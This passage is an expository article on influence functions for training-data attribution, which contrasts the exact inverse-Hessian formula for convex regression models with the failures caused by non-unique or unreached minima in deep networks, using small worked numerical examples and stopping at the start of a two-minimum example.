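# Influence functions in convex models and in deep learning: why they are easy to compute in one and hard in the other

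## What an influence function predicts and how the prediction is checked

An influence function is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to each training example's weight in training. Researchers use it to estimate, without retraining, what a model would have output if some of its training examples had been missing. They use these estimates, for instance, to find the training examples that led to a wrong prediction. In their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) state the general question as "What is each training instance's effect on a model?"

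Influence functions come from statistics. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trace them to Jaeckel, who called the idea the infinitesimal jackknife in 1972, and to Frank Hampel, who described the influence curve in 1974. Around 1980, Cook and Weisberg used influence functions to find the data points that most affect a regression, on datasets as small as 24 points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern classifiers, including neural networks.

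### Training weights and the straight-line prediction

The loss of a training example measures how badly the model does on it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the total loss small. In a training set of $n$ examples, we give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. An ordinary example has weight 1 and a removed example has weight 0. Weights can also take any value in between, which lets us differentiate with respect to them. The list $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ describes a dataset, and the list of all ones, $\mathbf{1}$, describes the full dataset.

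Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write $A(w)$ for the learning algorithm, which takes the weights and returns trained parameters. Everything about training other than the data, such as the architecture and the learning rate, sits inside $A$. A measurement $\phi$ then turns the parameters into a single number, often the loss on one test example. The output as a function of the weights is the composition of the two:

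$$f(w) = \phi(A(w)).$$

As a small example, let the training set be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the model have one parameter $\theta$, chosen to minimise $\sum_i w_i(\theta - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the $i$-th number. The minimising $\theta$ is the weighted mean of the numbers. If the measurement is $\theta$ itself, then $f(\mathbf{1}) = 4$.

Here anyone can compute $f$ for any weights. For a large network each new value of $f$ costs a training run, so one approximates $f$ by a straight line through the point where all weights are 1. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

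$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,(w_i - 1), \qquad I_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

The numbers $I_i$ are the influences. Removing a set $R$ of examples changes their weights from 1 to 0 and leaves the other weights alone, so the prediction for the model without $R$ is

$$\hat f = f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{i \in R} I_i.$$

The predicted estimate after removing data points is the original estimate minus the sum of their influences. In the example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and the influence of each number is $(y_i - 4)/4$, which gives −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. Without the 10, the predicted mean is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, while the true mean is 2.

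A positive influence means that the example pushes the output up. When the output is a test loss, such an example does harm. (Conventions vary: Koh and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, which flips the sign.)

A single derivative gives predictions for every possible subset of examples at once, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2020) uses this to speed up cross-validation, in which a statistician refits a model many times with different examples left out. However, the predicted effect of a group is always the sum of the predicted effects of its members. If the model could learn some fact from either of two near-duplicate examples, removing one changes almost nothing, so both influences are close to zero. Their sum is then also close to zero, even though removing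 both examples may change the model a great deal.

The shape of the training loss determines how hard the influences are to compute. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and all of them are zero at a minimum. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature, which is how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. It is strictly convex if that line stays above the graph everywhere between its ends, and then at most one setting of the parameters attains the minimum. The squared loss of the four numbers is a parabola in $\theta$, so it is strictly convex. For losses of this kind, $A(w)$ depends only on the weights, not on where the optimiser starts, and the influences usually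 follow from a short formula that contains the inverse of the Hessian. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so researchers either approximate the derivative or differentiate through the entire training run.

### Derivative error and extrapolation error

A prediction of this kind can be wrong for two reasons. Derivative error is the difference between the computed influence and the true derivative. Extrapolation error arises because the true derivative gives only the slope of $f$ at weight 1, while removal reduces the weight to 0. If $f$ is curved between those weights, a straight line with that slope can give the wrong value at 0.

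In the example with four numbers, all of the error comes from extrapolation. The influence of the 10 is exactly 1.5, yet the predicted mean after removing it is 2.5 and the true mean is 2. The prediction assumes a constant slope of 1.5, but the slope rises to about 2.7 as the weight of the 10 falls from 1 to 0. If an approximation had given an influence of 1.2 instead, the prediction would be 2.8, with a derivative error of 0.3 added to the extrapolation error of 0.5. The two errors can also cancel. An influence of 2.0 would be wrong as a derivative but would predict the mean exactly, so an accurate prediction does not prove that the derivative is correct.

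In this model, the predicted change equals the true change multiplied by the share of the data that remains. If one of four numbers is removed, the prediction is 75% of the true change. If one of a thousand is removed, it is 99.9%, and if half the data is removed, it is 50%, however large the dataset. The error follows a different formula in other models, but in well-behaved ones the linear approximation is also most reliable when the removed examples are a small part of the dataset.

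Two papers make similar distinctions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) counts the error of the straight-line approximation separately from four other sources of mismatch in neural networks. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the error caused by misdescribing the real training procedure, for example by assuming a simpler optimiser, from the error of the first-order expansion. The distinction matters because computing the derivative more carefully can reduce derivative error but not extrapolation error.

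### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct check, leave-one-out retraining, is to train the model again without one example, measure the change in the output, and compare it with the predicted change, $-I_i$. Koh and Liang did this for the training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image, and plotted predicted against actual changes in loss. Such a plot shows whether the predictions rank the examples correctly and whether they are the right size.

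Checking every example by retraining without it takes as many training runs as there are examples. The effect of any single example in a large dataset also tends to be tiny, so even a small disturbance in training can hide it.

### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a check that removes many examples at a time, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers train models on random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and record each model's output on a test example. They then use the influences to predict those outputs. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their rankings, averaged over test examples. A score of 1 means that predictions and outputs rank the subsets identically, and 0 is what chance would give.

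The table shows a worked example with four subsets of the four numbers, each leaving out two. The last column repeats the prediction with one wrong influence, −1 instead of the true −0.25 for the number 3. Ranks, from lowest to highest, are in brackets.

| Numbers removed | True mean after refitting | Prediction, correct influences | Prediction, one faulty influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6.5 (4) | 5.25 (4) | 5.25 (3) |
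| 2 and 3 | 5.5 (3) | 4.75 (3) | 5.5 (4) |
| 1 and 10 | 2.5 (2) | 3.25 (2) | 3.25 (1) |
| 3 and 10 | 1.5 (1) | 2.75 (1) | 3.5 (2) |

With $m$ subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a subset. The correct influences put all four subsets in the right order, every $d$ is zero, and the LDS is 1. With the faulty influence each subset is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

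A real evaluation needs far more than four subsets. Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500 models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the usual estimate is biased when there are few subsets. With the bias corrected, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 without the correction.

The table also shows the main weakness of the LDS, which is that it doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. The correct influences have a perfect LDS of 1 even though every change they predict is exactly half of the real one. The other predictions have the same average error size, 1.0, but an LDS of 0.6. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that a rank correlation ignores magnitudes because any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves it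 unchanged.

Koh and colleagues removed groups of related examples, up to a quarter of the training set, from logistic regression models trained on real data. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the absolute errors could be large and the predictions were mostly too small. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that a method can identify which deletions matter most, but checking how well it predicts the size of the rise in loss requires comparing the predicted and actual values directly.

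### Different seeds, different models

So far $f(w)$ has been one definite number. For neural networks it usually isn't, because training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order. A random seed fixes both choices, and two runs on the same data with different seeds end in different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that the thing to predict is how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Most work settles for the average. Ilyas and Engstrom show what this leaves out by splitting the expected squared error, averaged over seeds:

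$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average output exactly. The second is the variance of the output between seeds, which is irreducible because it doesn't depend on the prediction. If retraining on some subset gives a loss of 0.4 with half of the seeds and 0.6 with the other half, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.1 for every run.

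This variance also lowers the LDS, even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues measured the ratio of the variance between seeds to the variance between subsets. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. Among language models, it was 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. If the ratio is $\lambda$ and the tester averages $R$ runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, and the rank correlation behaves much the same. At a ratio of 3.43, a perfect predictor of the average would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Some of the low scores reported for image classifiers may therefore be due as much to noisy retraining as to bad influence estimates.

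Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise with single-model attribution, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data and predicts how that particular run would have ended with different weights on the training examples. The irreducible term is then zero in theory. Deng and colleagues note that floating-point precision and the behaviour of graphics processors leave some variation in practice, though they found it small. A perfect single-model method would also give the expected result across seeds, because one could average its predictions for many seeds. But a perfect predictor of that average may be of little use for predicting any one model.

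An influence score may also hold only for the training run it was computed from. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores of several common attribution methods vary considerably when only the shuffling of the data changes. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) scored the same blocks of training data in different runs of small language models learning arithmetic. The rank correlation of the scores between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser was never above 0.09, although the scores could predict retraining well within a run.

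An LDS is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the retrained models had in common. Park et al. and Vary et al. compute it against an average over seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom compute it against runs with the seed held fixed. In a fixed-seed test, a method built to predict the average scores lower because it does not predict the variation specific to that seed.

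## Linear and logistic regression: a formula that works

When the training loss is strictly convex, every run that reaches the minimum ends with the same parameters, whatever the random seed. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features, usually has such a loss. So does logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into the probability of a class. Practitioners often add a regularisation term, a penalty on large parameters such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which makes the loss strictly convex even when the data alone would not. With a strictly convex loss, the derivative of $f(w)$ has an exact formula.

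### Deriving the formula

Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss of example $j$, and let $\theta(w)$ be the parameters that minimise the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j \ell_j(\theta)$. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta(w)) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every choice of weights near 1, each with its own minimum. The left side therefore stays at zero as a weight changes, so its derivative with respect to that weight is zero too. The weight $w_i$ enters the left side in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of example $i$, and it also moves the minimum, which changes the gradients of all the examples. Differentiating gives one term for each:

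$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta) + \Big(\sum_j w_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(\theta)\Big)\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i} = 0.$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian $H$ of the training loss. Setting all weights to 1 and writing $\hat\theta$ for the parameters fitted to the full dataset, we can solve for the parameter change:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

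The negative gradient is the direction in which example $i$ pulls the parameters to reduce its own loss. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a distance, which is large where the total loss is nearly flat and small where it is sharply curved.

The last step is the chain rule. If $\phi$ is the loss on a test example, its influence is the slope of $\phi$ multiplied by the parameter change:

$$I_i = -\nabla \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

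This method is called implicit differentiation because it differentiates a condition that the minimum satisfies, rather than the steps the optimiser took to reach it. Every quantity in the formula is evaluated at the final parameters $\hat\theta$, so gradient descent from any starting point gives the same influences as solving the equations directly, provided that both reach the minimum. A regularisation term only adds its second derivative to $H$.

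*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) derives the parameter change in the same way. Koh and Liang instead expand the gradient condition for a slightly reweighted dataset and keep only the first-order terms. They average the loss over the $n$ examples, so in their notation removing an example changes its weight by $-1/n$, but the predictions are the same.

### The conditions

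The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum, since otherwise the first equation is false. Giordano and colleagues saw the effect of stopping short of it when they clustered the activity of mouse genes over time. Some common optimisers often stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the approximation worked poorly at those points. With a more precise optimiser, the approximation matched refitting considerably better.

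The Hessian must also be invertible, because otherwise the second equation does not determine the parameter change. It is invertible if it is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

Finally, the loss must be smooth enough to have a Hessian. Koh and Liang tested a case where it isn't, a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier whose hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, has a corner. Here $s$ measures how firmly the model puts an example on the correct side. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to it. The computed influences were far too large. Koh and Liang then kept the trained parameters but replaced the hinge with a smooth curve when computing influence. For the 100 most influential training images, the predictions then had a correlation of 0.95 with the results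 of retraining on the original loss. A much blunter curve still gave a correlation of 0.91.

The notation also assumes that each example has its own term in the loss. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) discusses models for which this fails. Cox regression, used to study survival times, compares each patient who dies with all those still under observation. Each patient therefore appears in many terms, and changing the weight on one term no longer removes that patient from the loss. The paper replaces the derivative with a finite difference and reports results close to those of leave-one-out retraining, at up to a thousand times the speed.

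### A line through three points

The formula is easy to check on a small dataset. Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), and fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by minimising $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (\theta x_i - y_i)^2$. The fitted slope is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 6}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{11}{14} \approx 0.786.$$

The gradient of one point's loss is $x_i(\theta x_i - y_i)$ and its second derivative is $x_i^2$, so the Hessian is the single number 14. At $x = 3$ the line passes through 33/14, which is 5/14 too high. The gradient of that point's loss is therefore 3 × 5/14 = 15/14, and its influence on the slope is −(15/14)/14, or about −0.077. The point pulls the line down, so influence predicts that removing it will raise the slope by about 0.077.

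The remaining points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie on a line of slope 1, so the real increase is 0.214. The prediction is much better for the point (1, 1), where the predicted change is −0.0153 and the true change is −0.0165.

The derivative is exact, so both errors come from extrapolation. If the point (3, 2) has weight $w$, the fitted slope is $(5 + 6w)/(5 + 9w)$. Its derivative is −0.077 at weight 1 but −0.6 at weight 0, nearly eight times as large.

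### Leverage

The error comes from the Hessian. Removing an example also removes the curvature it contributed, but the influence formula still divides by the old total. In the example, the point (3, 2) contributes 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so only 5 remain after its removal. Dividing the gradient 15/14 by 5 instead of 14 gives 0.214, the exact change.

This correction is one step of Newton's method, which replaces a loss by the parabola with the same slope and curvature and jumps to its lowest point. Applied to the loss without example $i$, starting from $\hat\theta$, it gives the parameter change

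$$(H - H_i)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of that example's own loss. Influence predicts $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ instead. For squared loss the parabola is the loss itself, so a single Newton step lands exactly on the new minimum.

Inverting a new matrix for every example would be expensive, but it isn't necessary in linear and logistic regression. There $H_i$ has the simple form $a_i x_i x_i^{\top}$, where $x_i$ is the list of features and $a_i$ is a number. An identity from linear algebra, the Woodbury formula, then gives

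$$(H - a_i x_i x_i^{\top})^{-1} x_i = \frac{H^{-1}x_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = a_i\, x_i^{\top} H^{-1} x_i.$$

The number $h_i$ is the leverage of the example. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature in the example's direction comes from the example itself. The Newton step is therefore the influence prediction divided by one minus the leverage. If the loss is half the squared error, then $a_i = 1$, and the leverage in the three-point example is $x_i^2/14$.

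| Point removed | Leverage | Change predicted by influence | Prediction divided by (1 − leverage) | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | −0.0153 | −0.0165 | −0.0165 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | −0.0612 | −0.0857 | −0.0857 |
| (3, 2) | 9/14 | 0.0765 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |

In linear regression, plain influence always underestimates the effect of removing a single point, because the exact change is the influence estimate divided by one minus the leverage, a number between 0 and 1. The shortfall grows with leverage, from 1% of the exact change at a leverage of 0.01 to 64% at 0.64.

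In linear regression without regularisation, the leverages of all examples add up to the number of parameters. Here they add up to 1. The average leverage is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the influence estimate is accurate for a typical example when there are many more examples than parameters. Regularisation lowers the leverages further, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed.

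The correction makes the predicted parameters exact, but a prediction of test loss can still be wrong because the test loss is curved. At the test point (4, 3), with half the squared error as the loss, the full model predicts 3.14 and has a loss of 0.01. Trained without the point (3, 2), the model predicts 4 and has a loss of 0.5, an increase of 0.49. Influence predicts an increase of only 0.04. Multiplying the slope of the test loss by the exact parameter change raises this to 0.12, which is still far too low. Evaluating the test loss directly at the corrected parameters avoids this error.

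### Logistic regression

In logistic regression with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the model gives example $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to class 1. At the minimum the zero-gradient condition, without regularisation, is

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

Each $p_i$ depends on the parameters through an exponential, so in general no formula solves this equation for $\theta$. An optimiser has to search for the solution. The derivative of that solution nevertheless has a closed form. The gradient of one example's loss is $(p_i - y_i)x_i$, its Hessian is $p_i(1-p_i)x_i x_i^{\top}$, and so

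$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i} = -H^{-1}(p_i - y_i)\,x_i, \qquad H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j x_j^{\top}.$$

An example on which the model is badly wrong has a large $p_i - y_i$ and so a large effect on the fitted parameters. The effect is larger still if few other examples vary in the same direction, since the inverse Hessian is then large in that direction.

Koh and Liang showed that the training-error factor and the inverse Hessian both matter. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of labelled digit images. When they left out the factor for training error, many images that the model already classified well appeared influential. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm. Pixel values are never negative, so the plain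 product of two images is never negative either, even when the images are two very different 7s and training on one harms the model's prediction for the other.

A Newton step is no longer exact for logistic regression, because the curvature $p_i(1-p_i)$ changes as the parameters move. The error is easy to calculate when the only feature is the constant 1, because the fit then has a closed form. With three examples of class 1 and one of class 0, the fitted probability is 0.75 and $\hat\theta = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$. Removing one example of class 1 lowers $\theta$ to $\ln 2$, a change of −0.405. Influence predicts −0.333. The leverage is 0.25, so the Newton step predicts −0.444, which is closer but too large in magnitude. Removing the example of class 0 instead leaves only one class, and $\theta$ grows without limit, but both approximations still predict a modest finite change. Adding a regularisation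 term keeps the minimum finite.

### Computing influence without inverting the Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters, forming the Hessian and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for all ten MNIST digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. For much larger models, the matrix would not fit in memory.

The influence formula uses only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector. Let $v$ be the gradient of the test loss and let $s = H^{-1}v$. Once $s$ is known, the influence of each training example on that test loss is a dot product, $-s^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$. Finding $s$ means solving $Hs = v$. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming the matrix, and Koh and Liang used two methods that solve the system using only these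 products.

The conjugate gradient method turns the equation into a minimisation problem. The function $\frac{1}{2}t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t$ has gradient $Ht - v$, so its minimum is at $t = H^{-1}v$. Each step requires one product with the Hessian, which takes a pass through the entire training set. In exact arithmetic $p$ steps are enough, and a good approximation usually needs far fewer.

Stochastic estimation avoids these full passes. It repeats the update

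$$u_{k} = v + (I - H)\,u_{k-1}, \qquad u_0 = v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the sequence settles at some $u$, then $u = v + u - Hu$, so $Hu = v$. For example, if $H$ is the number 0.5 and $v$ is 1, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. To guarantee this convergence, one first scales the loss so that the curvature is at most 1 in every direction. The saving comes from replacing $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. This is right on average but noisy, so Koh and Liang averaged several independent sequences.

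### The MNIST test

Koh and Liang ran their leave-one-out test on this ten-class digit model, with 55,000 training images and mild regularisation. When they solved the equation exactly with conjugate gradients, the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely across the 500 training images with the largest influence in either direction.

The stochastic method was also accurate with 10 sequences of 5,000 steps each, a total of 50,000 sampled images, which is fewer than the training set contains. A single sequence gave noisier results but could still identify the most influential images.

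The good match is what leverage would lead one to expect. With 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, the average leverage is at most about 0.14, and regularisation reduces it. The test also covers only single removals, and only images with large effects. (Koh and Liang ran a similar test on a small convolutional network, where the correlation was 0.86.)

### What the theory guarantees

Giordano and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the straight-line prediction for any set of weights. It depends on a number $\delta$, which measures how much the new weights can change the average gradient and the average Hessian over the whole range of possible parameters. If $\delta$ is small enough, then

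$$\big\|\hat\theta_{\text{predicted}}(w) - \hat\theta(w)\big\| \le C\,\delta^2.$$

Halving the disturbance to the data therefore divides the bound by four. The constant $C$ depends on the problem, and in principle one can calculate it from the data.

For a fixed number of removed examples, $\delta$ shrinks as the dataset size $n$ grows. If the individual gradients stay bounded, the error falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, while the effect of the removal usually falls only as $1/n$, so the error becomes small even relative to that effect. The theorem does not guarantee this for a fixed fraction of the data, because removing 10% of a million examples can disturb the averages as much as removing 10% of a thousand. Giordano and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which all the weight moves to the example with the largest gradient, where they would not expect the approximation to work.

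The constant grows quickly as the loss becomes flatter. In *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019), a sequel by Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, the leading part of the error bound grows with the cube of the size of the inverse Hessian, so halving the smallest curvature can make this part eight times as large.

In simulations on 50 random datasets with 100 features, Giordano and colleagues used the approximation to estimate leave-one-out cross-validation error for logistic regression and for Poisson regression, a model for counts. Their estimates were consistently lower than the exact values, as would be expected from leverage, but the gap was small compared with the improvement over using the training error. For logistic regression, the method was roughly ten times faster than refitting.

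These results suit datasets with many more examples than parameters. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, studied the case where the two numbers grow together and parameters may outnumber examples. They used the Newton step instead of plain influence. They proved that, if the features are normally distributed and there is a minimum amount of curvature, the largest error in any left-out example's fitted value shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters.

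The correction takes very little computation once the model is fitted. Rahnama Rad and Maleki tested it on recordings from neurons in a rat's brain, with 3,133 observations and 10,000 parameters. Their approximation took 7 seconds, whereas refitting without each observation in turn took 60,428 seconds, or almost 17 hours. The results agreed closely, even though the features did not satisfy the assumptions of the proof. Across their experiments, the approximation was less accurate when regularisation was extremely weak, especially with more parameters than examples.

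### Removing groups

Removing a group of points removes the curvature of all its members at once. In the three-point example, removing both (2, 2) and (3, 2) raises the slope by 0.214, to 1. The two influences nearly cancel, so their sum predicts a rise of only 0.015.

Koh and colleagues worked out the size of the error for exact duplicates. For a group of $k$ copies of one example, each with leverage $h$, the Newton step for a prediction is the group's influence divided by $1 - kh$. If the leverage is 0.09, the Newton step is only about 1.1 times the influence for one copy, but 10 times the influence for a group of ten.

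Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five real datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and images. They chose most of the groups to be as hard as possible for influence functions, for instance by grouping similar examples or those with the largest influence on one test example. The predicted effects of removal still ranked the groups well, though they were usually too small. Stronger regularisation improved the ranking.

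Taking a Newton step for each group removed most of the error, although this requires solving with a new Hessian every time. In tests on four of the datasets, the Newton predictions were close to the results of retraining on three, with somewhat larger errors on the fourth, the hospital records. For these models, then, plain influence fails mainly because it keeps the old Hessian. The change in curvature as the parameters move, which a single Newton step also ignores, matters much less.

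Predictions were too small, with one exception. When removing a group was expected to reduce the test loss, the actual reduction was often smaller than predicted. The test loss curves upwards, so a straight-line approximation overstates decreases.

The high rank correlations are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which influence and the Newton step gave opposite signs for a group's effect. In others, each group consisted of copies of a single example, and the factor $1/(1-kh)$ differed so much between groups that influence ranked them badly. Their theory allows large errors when regularisation is weak, and they left open why influence is so much more accurate on real datasets.

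The rank correlation was somewhat lower in one case where the groups arose naturally. Koh and colleagues used influence to predict the effect of removing all of one worker's examples from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers. The correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The most prolific worker had written 35,000 of the 392,702 examples, and retraining without them made the model worse, as predicted.

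### When parameters are as numerous as examples

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose applying the leverage correction to each example separately and then adding up the results. For a removed set $T$, the predicted change in the parameters is

$$\sum_{i \in T} \frac{H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)}{1 - h_i}.$$

In logistic regression the leverage is $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$. With this leverage, one calculation per example still gives a prediction for every possible group, which is the main convenience of influence functions. A full Newton step would need a new calculation for each group.

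Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions for images, emails and sounds. For the images and sounds, a pretrained network supplied the features, and they retrained only the logistic regression on top. One task, telling dogs from fish, had 2,048 features and 1,800 training images. Another, detecting spam, had 3,294 features and 4,137 emails. When they removed 0.1% to 5% of the data, plain influence usually underestimated the changes, while the rescaled version was close to both the Newton step and actual retraining.

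Two further experiments support the leverage explanation. With 512 features and 40,000 film reviews, the two methods performed similarly, but plain influence got worse as the number of reviews fell. The second experiment varied the strength of regularisation on the dog and fish images, and plain influence was accurate only when regularisation was strong.

The results also suggest an answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverage, plain influence underestimates their effects by about the same factor, so the ranking stays roughly the same. When leverage varies, the ranking can be wrong. This happened in a test with photographs of cats and dogs, where the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the researchers had chosen the groups, and a larger predicted effect sometimes went with a smaller actual one. The rescaled predictions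 were still accurate.

To compare the theoretical guarantees, Rubinstein and Hopkins informally work through linear regression on random, normally distributed features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound applies to removing groups of up to $n/\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of parameters. The bound of Giordano and colleagues applies up to $n/d^2$. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, the first limit is 200 and the second is below one, so the second bound doesn't cover even a single removal. Plain influence can do better in practice than its proof guarantees. Rubinstein and Hopkins's bound also applies only to the distance from the Newton step, not from the retrained model.

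The rescaled method still treats the members of a group as if they did not affect one another. Its proof assumes that different examples contribute curvature in nearly separate directions, which is plausible for random data with many features but false for duplicates. With the ten copies above, rescaling multiplies the prediction by only 1.1, but matching the Newton step requires a factor of 10. In the three-point example, it predicts a rise of 0.129 when (2, 2) and (3, 2) are removed, which is much better than 0.015 but well short of 0.214. Rubinstein and Hopkins also found visible errors on the sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews. Their method also requires an inverse Hessian, which they note can be infeasible to compute for very large models.

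## What breaks when the minimum is not unique or not reached

The influence formula describes how a minimum of the loss moves when the weight on a training example changes. It predicts the result of retraining only if the original training reached that minimum and retraining ends at the same minimum after it has moved. Neither condition is guaranteed for deep networks, because their losses have many minima and training usually stops before it reaches one. Models with one or two parameters can show what goes wrong, and they are small enough to check every number by hand.

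### A convex loss with a line of minima

Suppose a linear model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and is trained on two examples, with half the squared error as the loss. The input (1, 0) has the target 1, and the input (1, 1) has the target 2. Only the parameters (1, 1) fit both examples exactly, so the minimum is unique. The Hessian is also invertible, so the influence formula applies.

The second example has an influence of zero, because its gradient is its prediction error times its input, and the error is zero. Zero is the correct derivative, because (1, 1) remains the only minimum as long as the example has any positive weight.

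At weight 0, the single minimum abruptly becomes a line of minima, because the remaining example constrains only $\theta_1$, which must equal 1, and $\theta_2$ can take any value. A warm start, which continues from the trained parameters (1, 1), begins at one of these minima and stays there, which matches the influence estimate. A cold start begins again from the original initial parameters. If these were (0, 0), the run ends at (1, 0), because the second input of the remaining example is zero and training never changes $\theta_2$. The prediction at the test input (0, 1) then falls from 1 to 0, although the influence estimate is no change.

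Bae and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. They use the term "warm-start gap" for the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the already trained parameters. The next section discusses their measurements of this gap in small networks.

A real training run has a fixed number of steps, which turns the jump at weight 0 into a steep curve. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps from the origin, $\theta_2$ ends at about 0.99 if the second example has weight 0.05, at about 0.5 if it has weight 0.007, and at 0 if it has weight 0. Almost all of the change happens between weights 0.05 and 0. The slope at weight 1 does not reflect this change, so the error is entirely extrapolation error, in the terms used earlier.

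The leverage correction doesn't help here, because the second example has a leverage of exactly 1, which makes the corrected prediction zero divided by zero. It works if we add a small penalty, $0.005(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, so that the loss has a single minimum with or without the example. Removing the example then lowers $\theta_2$ by 0.99. Plain influence predicts a fall of only 0.01, but dividing that by one minus the leverage gives the exact answer, 0.99.

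The loss here is convex before and after the removal, so convexity alone does not make influence reliable. The minimum also has to be unique. A model with more parameters than training examples can have many minima even before anyone removes an example.

### A loss with two separate minima

The next example has one parameter, $t$, and the loss

$$\frac{t^4}{4} - \frac{t^2}{2} - ht.$$

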